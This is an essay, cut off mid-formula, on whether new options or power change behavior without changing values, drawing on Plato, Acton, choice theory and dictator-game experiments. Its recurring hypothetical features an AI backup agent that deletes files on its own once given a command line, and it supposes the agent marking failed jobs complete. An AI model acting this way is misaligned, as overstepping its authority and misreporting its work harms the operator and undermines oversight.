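# How new options change what an agent does when its values stay the same

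## Two explanations for changed behavior after a gain in power

People often behave differently after they gain power, and AI systems often behave differently after they get more tools or wider access. One explanation is that the gain changed what they want. The other is that they want the same things as before but can now do more. Both explanations fit the change in behavior, but they lead to different predictions about what the person or system would do if it lost the new powers, and what it would have done if it had gained them earlier.

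In a hypothetical case, a company uses a software agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step with little supervision, to monitor a nightly backup. The agent can only read the backup's log and write messages. One night the disk fills up, the backup fails, and the agent tells the administrator that the job failed for lack of space. A week later the company lets the agent run commands on the machine. When the disk fills up again, the agent deletes a batch of old files, restarts the backup and reports in the morning that the job has finished. An administrator who compares the two nights might well conclude that the agent has grown bolder or no longer defers to her, even though nobody has retrained it.

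### Options, dispositions and power

The command line in this example is a *tool*, something outside the language model that the model can call on to read or change the world. Tools usually come with *permissions*, rules in the surrounding software that let an action through or block it; the company could have installed the command line and still refused all deletions. The *model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they fix how it responds to each input. They were the same on both nights. The input was not quite the same, because on the second night it included a description of the command line. (Whether the same weights also mean the same values is a harder question, which belongs with the tests of AI models.)

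An agent's *option set* is all the actions it can take in a situation, given its tools, permissions, resources and skills. Its *disposition*, D, is how it would act in each situation it might face, including situations it has never met. Let A be the option set on the first night and B the option set on the second, which contains everything in A plus the commands. Then D(A) is what the agent does when choosing from A, here a report, and D(B) is what it does when choosing from B, here a repair. Since D is the same on both nights, the change from reporting to repairing is an *option effect*, a change in behavior that comes only from a change in the option set. In a *dispositional change*, a new disposition D′ replaces D, and the agent would choose differently even from its old options, so D′(A) differs from D(A). For example, the agent might not report a full disk on a night when it can only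 write.

We can tell whether an agent's disposition has changed by asking how it would now act with its old options. Suppose a king turns cruel after ten years on the throne. If he would treat his servants worse than he used to even with the options and risks he had as a prince, he has changed, however predictable the change may have been. Without the reference to old options, a disposition could cover every situation an agent might meet. The king would then always have been disposed to turn cruel after ten years on the throne, and nobody would ever count as having changed.

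In *Interpersonal Power*, the management scholars Sturm and Antonakis define power as "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". This definition is useful here because it already includes options. Discretion is the latitude of action open to the powerholder, and Wangrow, Schepker and Barker use the same phrase for managers' discretion in *Managerial Discretion*. The means can be punishment, incentives, expertise or charisma. Sturm and Antonakis reject the narrower view of power as control over valued resources. One of their counterexamples is a society where only men may vote. The men have more power because they have an action that the women lack.

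In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues start from this definition and infer that a person with more options and more subordinates has more power. *Power to* is how many courses of action the agent may choose among, and *power over* is how many others depend on its decision. The backup agent gained *power to*, but its *power over* others grew only to the extent that people relied on the files it could now delete. Sturm and Antonakis use "power to" slightly more broadly, to mean the production of intended effects. Their definition is useful because counting options alone can be misleading: a thousand commands that all print the date would give the agent almost no power.

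If options are part of what power is, then "power caused the change" is true under both explanations, so it doesn't show which one is correct. Any comparison of powerful and powerless people involves people with different options, and that difference alone might explain why they behave differently.

### Four causes of changed behavior

It might also account for none of it. Suppose a clerk in a town's purchasing office becomes its head and then behaves worse. She may always have wanted to steer contracts to her brother's firm and can now sign them, which is an option effect. She may take home supplies that were always within her reach, because nobody checks the head's cupboard. This is a *cost change*, a change in the drawbacks, for the agent, of an action it could already take. Years of being deferred to may have taught her to despise the public, so that she would now be rude to callers even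 if she were a clerk again, which is dispositional change. Or the town may tend to promote ruthless clerks. Heads of offices will then be more ruthless than clerks on average, even though promotion changed none of them, and this difference is a *selection effect*.

New options and lower costs are easy to confuse, because in both cases a person starts doing something that she "could not" do before. A small model by Bendahan and colleagues helps to keep them apart. A leader chooses an amount x to take for herself, anywhere from zero up to a maximum, x_max. Each unit is worth l to her and costs her followers, taken together, more than l. A social norm allows her to take n. Beyond n, each further unit costs her something in conscience, and this psychological cost, written here as c(p), depends on her power p. With L for what she has at the start, her utility is

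U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0).

The leader has no reason to hold back until she reaches the norm, n. She takes more than n only if l is greater than c(p). If l is 5 and c is 6, she stops at n. If a gain in power lowers c to 4, she takes the maximum, x_max, even though she could have taken that amount before. New options instead raise x_max and leave c unchanged. A leader whose c is 4 then takes more, because she was already willing to break the norm, but a leader whose c is 6 still stops at n.

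The model assumes that c falls as p rises, which Bendahan and colleagues base on earlier psychological studies. Unlike a penalty, guilt comes from the leader's own conscience, so a fall in c could reflect a change in her circumstances or in the leader herself. If she feels less guilty because her followers have become distant to her, and feels the guilt again as soon as she is back among them, "cost change" is a fair name for what happened. If the guilt stays low after she returns to her old position, she herself has changed. The formula looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires observing her with her old options and in her old surroundings.

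Selection is a different problem because it requires no change in anyone. Sturm and Antonakis trace the concern back to Plato, who wanted to keep people whom power would tempt out of office. They note that corrupt people may seek power, so much of the fieldwork on officeholders cannot separate the effect of the office from the character of those who sought it. Bendahan and colleagues raise the same difficulty. Assigning power at random removes it, which is one reason laboratory experiments matter so much to the subject.

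Real promotions usually mix the four causes. In Government Executive's *Yes, Power Corrupts, But Power Also Reveals*, the psychologist Adam Grant describes how Frank Lloyd Wright claimed credit for a cottage that experts attribute to his employer, Louis Sullivan. As a young draftsman, Wright called Sullivan the Master and himself a good pencil in Sullivan's hand. In 1932 he wrote that he had been responsible for the work, and in 1949 he claimed the design outright. He could have made that claim in the 1890s, but Sullivan was then more famous than he was and still alive to dispute it. By the height of his career, Wright also insisted that his apprentices name him as head architect on every document, whatever his part in the project. He couldn't have done this as a draftsman, because he had no apprentices. Fame may also have changed him, and architects who fight for credit may be more likely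 to become famous. Grant leans toward the view that Wright had the trait all along, and points to his earlier refusal to pay his own son a regular salary. This is the right kind of evidence because it predates the gain in power, but a single family quarrel over pay is weak support.

### The ring of Gyges

Book II of Plato's *The Republic* contains an early statement of the idea that a lack of power can hide what a person would do. Glaucon, who argues against justice so that Socrates will have to answer him, claims that people act justly against their will and "because they have not the power to be unjust". He supports this with the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia, who takes a gold ring from a corpse he finds after an earthquake opens the ground. At a meeting of the shepherds, Gyges discovers that turning the ring's setting toward the inside of his hand makes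 him invisible and turning it back makes him visible again. After testing the ring several more times, he gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

Glaucon next imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and predicts that they would act alike. He says no one would leave other people's property alone if he could safely take what he liked from the market, walk into any house, and kill people or free them from prison as he pleased.

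This list does not separate inability from impunity. A shepherd without the ring can take a loaf from a market stall, but he will probably get caught, and the ring removes that risk. He could hardly walk past the guards of a prison and let someone out without it. New options can also make old ones more attractive. Gyges could have tried to become a messenger at any time, but the errand became worth having once he could do something at court that a visible man could not. An observer who saw only the old action become more frequent might wrongly infer that the man's values had changed.

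Glaucon does see that reputation spoils the test. If a just man is honored for being just, nobody can tell whether he cares about justice or the honors, so Glaucon would strip him of them and have everyone think him the worst of men until he dies. The unjust man would get a perfect reputation. This severe design is meant to remove every reward for good conduct, so that only the man's disposition is left to explain it.

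The story is weak evidence because Plato decides how it ends. He also doesn't say what Gyges wanted before the earthquake, so a reader could think that the ring corrupted him.

### "Power corrupts" and "power reveals"

The best-known statement of that rival view is Lord Acton's "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," which was part of an argument about how historians should judge the powerful. It comes from a letter of April 5, 1887, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, in which Acton criticized the historian Mandell Creighton for being too mild toward the popes. Creighton wanted historians to judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favor. Acton wanted a presumption against people in power, which grew stronger the more power they had, because historians had to make up for the lack of any legal accountability.

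The sentences around it introduce other causes. One is the absence of legal reckoning, which removes a penalty. Acton's examples are Elizabeth, who reportedly asked a jailer to murder Mary, and William III, who reportedly ordered a minister to wipe out a clan. A man with no jailer or minister to command could not commit these crimes. Acton also holds that great men are almost always bad, even when they have only influence, and that authority corrupts them further. The remark about great men could equally be about who becomes great or about what greatness does to them. Acton was giving historians a standard of judgment, and the letter does not try to show that office altered any particular ruler's character.

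The opposite saying, that power reveals character, is much older than Acton. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle quotes the sage Bias as saying that ruling office "will show the man". Plutarch considers both views in *Sulla* (in a 1916 translation). Marius had been harsh from the start, and power "intensified, not altered, his disposition". Sulla was harder to explain, because he had been a merry young man, easily moved to tears of pity, and became a tyrant. Plutarch wonders whether high office reverses a man's nature or uncovers a baseness that was already there, and leaves the question for another treatise.

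Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, is today the best-known advocate of the view that power "reveals", and he explains it in two ways. In the first, the person could have taken the action all along, but something held them back. From the Green Notebook's *The Climb to Power Conceals* (2025) quotes a passage from Caro's book *Working* in which he says that a climber has to conceal what he wants to do. Caro made a similar point in *Robert Caro*, an interview with Coutu for the Harvard Business Review, where he said that once a leader doesn't need anybody anymore, others can see how he always wanted to treat people. In the second explanation, the person lacked the means to act. Truthdig's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power* quotes Caro on having "enough power to do what you always wanted to do".

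Johnson's life has examples of both. While he was rising, he made himself a "professional son" to lonely, powerful men such as the House speaker Sam Rayburn and the senator Richard Russell. He invited one to Sunday brunch and the other to dinner so that neither would see how he behaved with the other. He could have been rude to Rayburn then, though with serious consequences, but he had no way to pass a civil rights act until he controlled the Senate.

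So "reveals" covers both released inhibition, which is mostly a matter of weaker deterrents, and new opportunity, which is an option effect. Older writers divide the same way. Aristotle points to opportunity, agreeing with Bias because a ruler necessarily deals with other people, and many who manage virtue in their own affairs fail at it toward their neighbors. Plutarch points to inhibition in a passage that From the Green Notebook also quotes, where he says that security brought out a corruption Philip V of Macedon had long been too afraid to show. Grant combines the two explanations when he writes that Wright has "fewer reasons to kiss up and more opportunities to kick down".

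Much of the psychology behind the modern slogan concerns inhibition alone. Matthew Hutson's survey of this research, *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (Nautilus, 2017), includes an experiment in which an annoying fan blew on the participants. Those made to feel powerful were more likely to move or unplug it. Everybody could reach the fan, so new options cannot explain the difference. Power may not explain it either, because experiments of this type often ask people only to remember having had power, and Sturm and Antonakis warn that participants may pick up on what the experimenter hopes to see.

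Hutson expects good people to become better with power and bad people worse, whereas Glaucon expected the two to become alike. Both assume that power leaves character unchanged. But Hutson also concludes that we shouldn't expect power to change people's behavior dramatically, and that how they act when few are watching is a good guide. This is sensible advice when power releases inhibitions, because the penalty is already gone when nobody is watching. It fails when power creates new opportunities, because an unchanged disposition can then produce conduct unlike anything before it. A shepherd without a ring has never been among sleeping guards, so his record doesn't show what he would do there. Similarly, an administrator can learn very little from a year of polite failure reports about what her agent will do with a command line.

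The evidence therefore has to show whether the agent would have acted this way before if it had been able to. The answer is useful only if the penalties and the choice of agent are the same before and after the gain in power.

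## What fixed preferences predict when an option is added

In the standard economic model of choice, an agent assigns every option a number, its *utility*, and picks the available option with the highest number. If the agent's values are fixed, these numbers stay the same when options are added or removed. Real officials and language models don't follow this model exactly, but it yields a definite prediction about how a new option can change behavior, which an observer can test.

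### Moving to the new option

Let A be the old option set and a the agent's choice from it, so that u(a), the utility of a, is higher than the utility of anything else in A. Now add a new option n to make the larger set B. If u(n) is below u(a), then a is still the best option available and the agent goes on choosing it. If u(n) is above u(a), the agent switches to n. It cannot switch to another old option b, because a is still on offer and u(a) is still higher than u(b). (An agent that is indifferent between two old options may pick either of them on a given day, so the argument leaves ties aside.)

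Economists usually state this in reverse. An agent that picks x from a large set must still pick x when other options are removed. This is *contraction consistency*, which the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) pairs it with property beta, a rule about ties, and the two together characterize utility maximization. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, use an older name, Chernoff's condition, and rank it as the weakest of four standard requirements for rational choice.

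If an agent picks exactly one option from every possible set, contraction consistency is also enough to guarantee that it behaves as if it had a fixed ranking, whatever process produces its choices. The agent's pick from the full set goes first in the ranking, its pick from the remaining options goes second, and so on until the options run out. Contraction consistency then requires the agent to pick the highest-ranked member of any smaller set, because it already picked that member from a larger set that included all the others.

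Suppose the backup agent could always report a failed job, note it in the log, or mark it as complete, and for months it chose to report. If it starts deleting old files once it has the command line, its old ranking can explain that. But the command line alone can't explain why it would start marking failed jobs as complete, at least in this simple model. The agent may have changed, or the administrator may have stopped checking the messages, which would change the penalties the agent expects and therefore its utilities.

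### Choices that vary from trial to trial

People and language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one surprising choice proves little. *Random utility* models allow for this. Imagine an urn full of slips of paper, each with a complete ranking of all the options, old and new. Before each choice the agent draws a slip, takes the best available option on it and puts the slip back. The agent's values are fixed in the sense that nobody changes the contents of the urn. In the notation of *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), slightly simplified, the probability of choosing a from A is

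P(a, A) = μ(rankings that put a above everything else in A),

where μ is the share of slips with those rankings.

After n is added, a wins only on slips where it beats n as well as everything else in A. It already won on all of those slips, so its share cannot rise. This is *regularity*: P(a, B) ≤ P(a, A) whenever B contains everything in A. Checking one added option at a time is enough, as *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) points out, because any larger set can be built from a smaller one by adding one option at a time. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on which products a shop should carry, reports that economists commonly view regularity as the weakest form of rational choice.

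Regularity also holds for a group of people with different tastes, as long as each person has a fixed ranking. Adding an option cannot raise the share of the group that chooses an existing one, so a researcher can use the test even when each person can be observed only once. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example of a violation. Two imaginary people choose between x and y, and on average they pick x 45 percent of the time. When z is added, the average rises to 55 percent. Differences between fixed rankings cannot explain this rise. Both people choose with some randomness, and each violates regularity individually, with one picking x 30 percent of the time instead of 20 and the other 80 percent instead of 70.

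The comparison requires the same mix of people choosing from each set, because a difference in who chooses could otherwise raise an old option's share. With 100 choices from each set, a rise from 45 to 55 percent could also easily be chance, because its standard error is about 7 points.

### A small gap and a complete switch

The following table uses made-up, fixed utilities for the backup agent. One version of the agent always takes the option with the highest utility. The other is noisy and follows the multinomial logit, a common random utility model in which each option's share of choices is proportional to *e* raised to its utility.

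| Option | Utility | Best option only, before | Best option only, after | Noisy, before | Noisy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the failure | 2.0 | 100% | 0% | 66.5% | 38.3% |
| Note it in the log | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 24.5% | 14.1% |
| Mark the job as complete | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| Delete old files and restart (new) | 2.1 | – | 100% | – | 42.4% |

The agent that always takes the best option goes from reporting every night to never reporting because it values deletion 0.1 more than reporting. If deletion had been worth 1.9, adding the command line would have changed nothing. Two agents with these different values for deletion would have behaved identically until they got the command line. The size of a change in behavior is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the agent prefers the new action. It is also no guide to the harm, since the lost files may matter far more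 to the company than to the agent.

Noise makes the switch less abrupt. In the noisy version, the agent chooses every old option less often, as regularity requires, but it still reports on more than a third of nights. If all the utilities were a hundred times larger, which is equivalent to cutting the noise to a hundredth, the agent would choose deletion more than 99.99 percent of the time. A more consistent agent can therefore change its behavior more abruptly than an erratic one with the same average preferences.

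### Old first steps toward new options

An old first step can become worth taking because of where it now leads, as the messenger's errand did for Gyges. Suppose the backup agent first chooses between reporting a failure at once, which is worth 5, and opening a detailed log that lists the files on the disk. It can still report after opening the log, but the delay lowers the value to 4. Once it has the command line, it can instead open the log, delete some of the listed files and restart the backup, which is worth 8.

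The agent chooses its first step by working backward from the second. Before it had the command line, the best outcome it could reach after opening the log was worth 4, so it reported at once. With the command line, the best outcome it can reach after opening the log is worth 8, so it opens the log. An observer who counts first steps sees the agent go from never opening the log to always opening it, although that action was already available and no outcome has changed in value.

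Contraction consistency holds again if the options are whole plans. The agent used to have two plans, "report at once" (value 5) and "open the log, then report" (value 4). The command line adds a third, "open the log, then delete" (value 8), and the agent switches to it.

Even completed sequences can mislead an observer if the agent doesn't know what it will find. Let q be the chance that the log lists files the agent can safely delete. Opening the log is then worth 8q + 4(1 − q), which is more than 5 whenever q is above one quarter. On nights when the log lists no such files, the agent will open it and then report, which it could always have done but never did before. Its plan is new ("open the log, delete if it's safe, otherwise report"), but the observer can't see the deletion step because the agent didn't need it. A tester can avoid the problem by starting every trial with the log already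 open, so that only the last choice remains.

### New options that carry information

An agent can also learn something about its old options from a new one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Going home was already possible, so the guest has switched from one old option to another. The guest switched because the offer revealed what sort of person the host is, not because the guest's values changed.

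Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrate this with an example about coffee and marijuana, alongside an older one from Luce and Raiffa. In the older example, a diner orders fish from a menu of fish and steak. The waiter then tells him that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner changes his order to steak. He switches because, in his experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he wouldn't trust a mediocre one to cook a steak.

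An experimenter can separate the information from the option by giving one without the other. If the waiter says that the kitchen makes frog's legs but has run out, the diner should still switch to steak. Adding options by lottery, and telling participants so, also helps, because they then learn nothing about the restaurant from the addition. The instructions for a software agent's new tool need the same care, because a language model might infer from them that it is working for an expert or being tested. The instructions might also mention a feature the agent already had but had never noticed, which would increase its use of that feature.

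### Choosers who care what else is on offer

In other cases the agent learns nothing new but still ranks two options differently depending on what else is on offer, which is called *menu dependence*. In Sen's example, a guest at a party sees several pears and one apple on a tray. He would like the apple, but he takes a pear because it is rude to take the only fruit of its kind. If there were two apples, he would take one. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, an arbitrator divides gains between two parties and considers how far each falls short of the most she could have received. If the best outcomes for one party are no longer possible, the old settlement gives her the most she could receive, and only the other party falls short. The arbitrator therefore changes the settlement, even though the old one is still available.

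Good manners and fairness are respectable reasons for a new option to change someone's choice, but other cases look more like weak judgment. In the *attraction effect*, adding a decoy that is worse than x in every respect, but not worse than y in every respect, makes people choose x more often. For example, a shopper who hesitates between a light laptop and a cheap one may choose the light one after seeing a third that is slightly heavier and more expensive than it. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) reproduces this pattern in a model where the decoy changes which attributes matter to the chooser. If the relevant attributes stay the same, the model obeys regularity. *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) models a person who is always in one of two states, each with its own utilities. That person satisfies regularity if the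 probability of each state is constant, but can show the attraction effect if the probabilities depend on the menu.

An extra option can also make a choice less appealing. In *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020), travelers dislike having many alternatives, so regularity can fail when the network gains a road. A new exit might make a junction less appealing and send drivers to an old route that avoids it. With gifts, an added option can shift the norm by which people judge the existing ones. When it raises what *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* calls the normative ceiling, this version of menu dependence predicts that only the less selfish old options can gain probability and that the more selfish ones lose it.

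Menu dependence shows that an agent can have a fixed disposition without a fixed ranking. The guest's disposition, D, is to take a pear when the tray holds one apple and an apple when it holds two. His choices violate contraction consistency, but his disposition has not changed. So when an agent switches between old options after a new one is added, the switch is evidence against a fixed ranking but is not enough to show that the disposition changed. The natural next step is to remove the second apple. A menu-dependent guest will take a pear again. If he now takes the only apple, something about him or his surroundings has changed.

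Sen concluded from such examples that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond by making rationality conditional on a norm. The norm rules out taking the single apple, and the guest chooses the best remaining option.

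Another response is to describe the options more fully. Bhattacharyya and colleagues count choosing x from one set and choosing x from another as separate options if they differ in a feature the agent cares about. Taking the last apple is then a different act from taking one of two, so the guest's choices are consistent again. Hudík complains in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option stays the same and have relied on intuition. Without such an account, a theorist could label every option with the set it came from. No two sets would then share an option, and contraction consistency could never fail.

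### What past choices leave open

An observer can learn an agent's whole ranking of the old options by repeatedly removing its favorite and seeing what it picks next. But this ranking does not determine where a new option belongs. With three old options, a fourth could rank in any of four places, all consistent with the agent's past choices. The observer can narrow these down by assuming that the agent cares about features the old and new options share, such as money or time, though the prediction then depends on whether that assumption is correct.

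Prediction has limits even when the observer knows what the agent wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system whose environment changes after an observer has watched it. The system maximizes a known utility, scored from 0 to 1, and correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The observer has data from that environment on every decision, including ones the system doesn't favor, but doesn't know the system's world model, which is its picture of what causes what.

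The running example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments for five equally common kinds of patient. Two of the kinds have one level of blood pressure and the other three have another. Treatment 1 works for three of the five kinds and treatment 0 for two. Then every patient starts taking a second drug, which sets blood pressure to the level that only two of the kinds had before. Those two kinds respond as they did before, so treatment 1 works for both and treatment 0 for one. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds respond at that level, so different world models can fit all the data equally well. In one such model, treatment 1 would now work for 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In another, the figures are 40 percent and 80 percent. A system with the first model would choose treatment 1 and a system with the second would choose treatment 0, although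 both have the same preferences and behaved alike before.

Bellot and colleagues call the difference in expected utility between two decisions the preference gap. Without data, the gap between the two treatments could be anything from −1 to 1. The two familiar kinds of patient contribute 0.2 in favor of treatment 1, and the three unfamiliar kinds can add or subtract up to 0.6, so the data narrow the range to between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

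Their first theorem makes this reasoning an exact test: an observer can rule out a decision if some alternative would beat it even when every unfamiliar case goes against the alternative. In the simplest version, the share of all cases that are familiar and in which the alternative succeeds must exceed the same share for the decision plus the share of unfamiliar cases. Treatment 1 fails this test, because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. It would pass if 90 percent of patients had already been at the new blood pressure, and 60 percent of all patients had been both at that level and cured by treatment 1, against 30 percent for treatment 0, because 0.6 is more than 0.3 + 0.1. When no alternative passes, there are always two world models that fit everything observed but disagree about which decision is better, so no method of analysis could settle the question from the same data.

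Observations from several environments tighten the bounds. If the system learns that something about the patients has changed but not how, no amount of past behavior can rule out any decision. Knowing how common high blood pressure is in the new population generally helps, but in the example, both treatments remain possible when the share of patients with high blood pressure rises from 40 to 90 percent.

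These results also depend on knowing the utility. Suppose the system uses its own measure of whether a patient is healthy. If that measure agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 percent of the cases that the doctors count as healthy, the worst case for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nothing is known about how the two measures relate, the worst case falls to −1 and the data are useless for this purpose.

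The analysis assumes that the environment changes while the available decisions stay the same, but new tools or powers add decisions. An added decision can be harder to predict because the observer has no record of what it does in practice or what the agent expects from it. Suppose an old option is worth 0.6 to the agent and the new one could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The new option's value minus the old one's is then between −0.6 and 0.4, so the observer can't rule out either choice. The prediction becomes easy if the observer knows the agent's utility and has good reason to think the agent understands the new tool, but an administrator usually has only partial knowledge of both.

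### Can fixed preferences explain anything at all?

Someone might object that fixed preferences are compatible with any behavior. Whenever an agent acts differently, a defender of the theory can look for a constraint that changed at the same time and, if none turns up, assume a hidden one. On this view, whether preferences count as stable depends only on how we choose to explain the change in behavior.

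In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) defend almost exactly the practice that the objection criticizes. They propose treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. When behavior changes, they argue, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes rather than attribute it to a change in taste. They think explanations based on changing tastes have been "a convenient crutch" for failed analysis.

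Stigler and Becker's main example is a person who listens to more and more good music. In their account, the listener wants music appreciation, which takes time and skill to produce. Listening builds skill, so each later hour yields more appreciation. The listener therefore consumes more of it with the same tastes as before, rather than acquiring a taste for the music, as the usual explanation has it. Heroin use, by contrast, makes later euphoria harder to produce, so users get less of it. They may still take more heroin if their demand for euphoria falls only a little as it becomes harder to produce.

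This kind of explanation could be stretched too far. One could say that a king who turns cruel on the throne had accumulated skill in cruelty, which made it easier for him. Stigler and Becker partly concede the point. They say that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they call it trivial in one respect, since it amounts to advising economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They ask readers to judge it by whether it yields better predictions than its rival. One of its predictions is that if use of a good rises with exposure, demand will be sensitive to price when the habit is beneficial and insensitive when it is harmful.

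A theorist who may choose the constraints after seeing the behavior can make fixed preferences fit anything. The assumption of fixed preferences becomes testable when the experimenter states the constraints beforehand and holds the penalties, the information and the starting point constant. Under those conditions, adding an option should not increase the share of choices that go to any existing option, and removing it should restore the old shares. Agents that receive the option early should also treat it the same way as agents that receive it late. The attraction effect shows that the first of these predictions sometimes fails for people. A theorist who attributes such a failure to a hidden penalty should say what other behavior that penalty would affect.

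Taking the new option away does not always reveal whether an agent's values have changed. Suppose a promotion makes a clerk greedy for bribes that nobody offers to clerks. Back in her old job, she would behave as she did before, because none of her choices there would depend on the part of her ranking that changed. To detect the change, a researcher would have to compare her with similar clerks who had a chance to take such bribes before any promotion. The test is hard to run on the music listener for a different reason: skills are part of the option set, and nobody can take away the ones built by ten years of listening. Software agents are unusually good subjects for this test because an administrator can remove their access to a command line in a minute.

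### Options the agent has never represented

So far we have assumed that the agent had ranked the new option before it became available. An agent that has never thought of the option may not have ranked it. Stigler and Becker quote the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who held that tastes usually begin in "an initial state of vagueness" and take definite form through experience. He thought that in fashion, designers propose something and the public's vague inclinations settle around it. Stigler and Becker reject this account of fashion, but any agent's preferences could form this way when it meets something new.

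An agent can have a disposition toward a new option without having a preference about it. Its disposition already includes whatever it would do if offered the option. For example, a language model with fixed weights will respond to a description of a tool invented after the model was trained. But a preference should also stay the same when the option is worded differently. If the backup agent deletes files when the manual's instruction is "free up space" but refuses when it is "remove old backups", its choice depends on the wording, and deletion has no single place in its ranking.

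What fixed preferences predict about a new option depends largely on whether it leads to familiar outcomes. A clerk may never have thought of splitting a large invoice into small ones to avoid an audit. But if she has always wanted more money and has no scruples about where it comes from, her existing ranking of outcomes applies to the scheme as soon as someone explains it. A tester who described the scheme in several ways would expect roughly the same answer each time.

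When an outcome is unlike anything an agent has had to compare, the agent may form its preference during the first encounter. Its later choices would then depend on which description or new option it encountered first, and two agents with identical histories up to that point could end up with different rankings. In that case, it would be wrong to say that power revealed what the agent had always wanted, even though its disposition had not changed before the choice.

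## Laboratory experiments that give people more options

In a laboratory, a researcher can give an extra option to people chosen by lottery and leave everyone else with the old ones. The lottery rules out selection effects, and a session usually lasts minutes, so the participants' values have little time to change. But the experiments give people only a little power. Most use a version of the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to divide a few dollars with strangers who have no say.

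### A fourth way to divide the money

Bendahan and colleagues ran their first experiment with 478 business students in Switzerland and picked 162 at random as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about her own pay and her followers' pay, with the followers sitting in the same room. Leaders had one or three followers and three or four options. The table shows the options for a leader with one follower, in points worth 5.6 US cents each.

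| Option | Leader gets | Follower gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 410 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 400 |
| Very antisocial (only in the four-option version) | 370 | 10 | 380 |

The leaders read a numbered list that labeled the first option "default" and described how each of the others would raise or lower everyone's pay. They never saw the words "prosocial" or "antisocial". Compared with the default, both antisocial options took six points from the follower for every five they gave the leader.

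Bendahan and colleagues counted a choice of either antisocial option as corrupt. They estimated the probability of a corrupt choice at .39 for leaders with one follower and three options, .59 for those with one follower and four options, .61 for those with three followers and three options, and .78 for those with three followers and four options.

Each leader saw only one version of the game and didn't know there were others. The leaders with four options had no reason to think they had been promoted, so feeling promoted can't explain why more of them took money from their followers. The difference was that they could earn 150 extra points, while the others could earn at most 50.

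A fixed ranking can explain the rise from .39 to .59 only if the new option accounts for it. Regularity is the rule that adding an option cannot raise the share of choices that go to any existing option. If it holds, the moderate antisocial option should not gain any leaders, so the combined share for the two antisocial options can rise by no more than the share of leaders who pick the very antisocial one. The combined figure can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't separate the old antisocial option from the new one.

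In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same payoffs with students at another European university and published the separate counts. They analyzed 149 leaders. Each percentage below is a share of the leaders in its column.

| Choice | 1 follower, 3 options | 1 follower, 4 options | 3 followers, 3 options | 3 followers, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 16 (38.1%) | 7 (16.3%) | 8 (23.5%) | 5 (16.7%) |
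| Prosocial | 16 (38.1%) | 13 (30.2%) | 17 (50.0%) | 11 (36.7%) |
| Antisocial | 10 (23.8%) | 14 (32.6%) | 9 (26.5%) | 7 (23.3%) |
| Very antisocial | – | 9 (20.9%) | – | 7 (23.3%) |
| All leaders | 42 | 43 | 34 | 30 |

Among leaders with one follower, antisocial choices of both kinds rose from 10 of 42 to 23 of 43, an increase of 30 percentage points, which is about three times its standard error. Smaller shares chose the default and the prosocial option, which is consistent with regularity, the principle that adding an option should not make an existing one more likely to be chosen. But the share choosing the moderate antisocial option rose from 23.8 to 32.6 percent, which violates regularity.

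This rise is smaller than its standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Among leaders with three followers, the moderate option fell slightly, from 26.5 to 23.3 percent. The counts are compatible with fixed rankings but are a weak test of them. Each group would need about 200 leaders for a rise of 9 points to be two standard errors from zero.

Giurge and colleagues consider whether the new, very antisocial option may have made the moderate one more attractive. Leaving the follower with 130 points may look almost decent next to leaving him with 10. They doubt that this happened, because leaders with four options moved to the very antisocial option rather than mainly to the moderate one. But both could have happened, since with one follower, nine leaders chose the new option and four more chose the moderate one than when there were three options. They suggest having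 the same leader choose from three options and from four, which would show directly which leaders switch and to which option.

Another reason for caution about this experiment is that Giurge and colleagues excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that they could have guessed who their followers were. When the researchers put these leaders back in, the effect of the extra option on self-interested behavior was no longer significant. They suggest that leaders who can identify their followers may hold back, which would be a change in the downsides of acting selfishly. Another possibility is that the result is fragile.

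Their measure of self-interest is also flawed, because it runs from 1 for the default to 4 for the very antisocial option, and only leaders with four options could score a 4. The average would rise even if the only change were that selfish leaders took 150 extra points instead of 50. Counting leaders, as in the table, avoids this problem. But the counts don't adjust for how Giurge and colleagues rewarded participants. Some took part only for money and others also for course credit, and money-only leaders were more common in the four-option groups.

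### What a simple fixed preference can explain

Suppose a leader with one follower values each option at

U = own payoff + *a* × follower's payoff,

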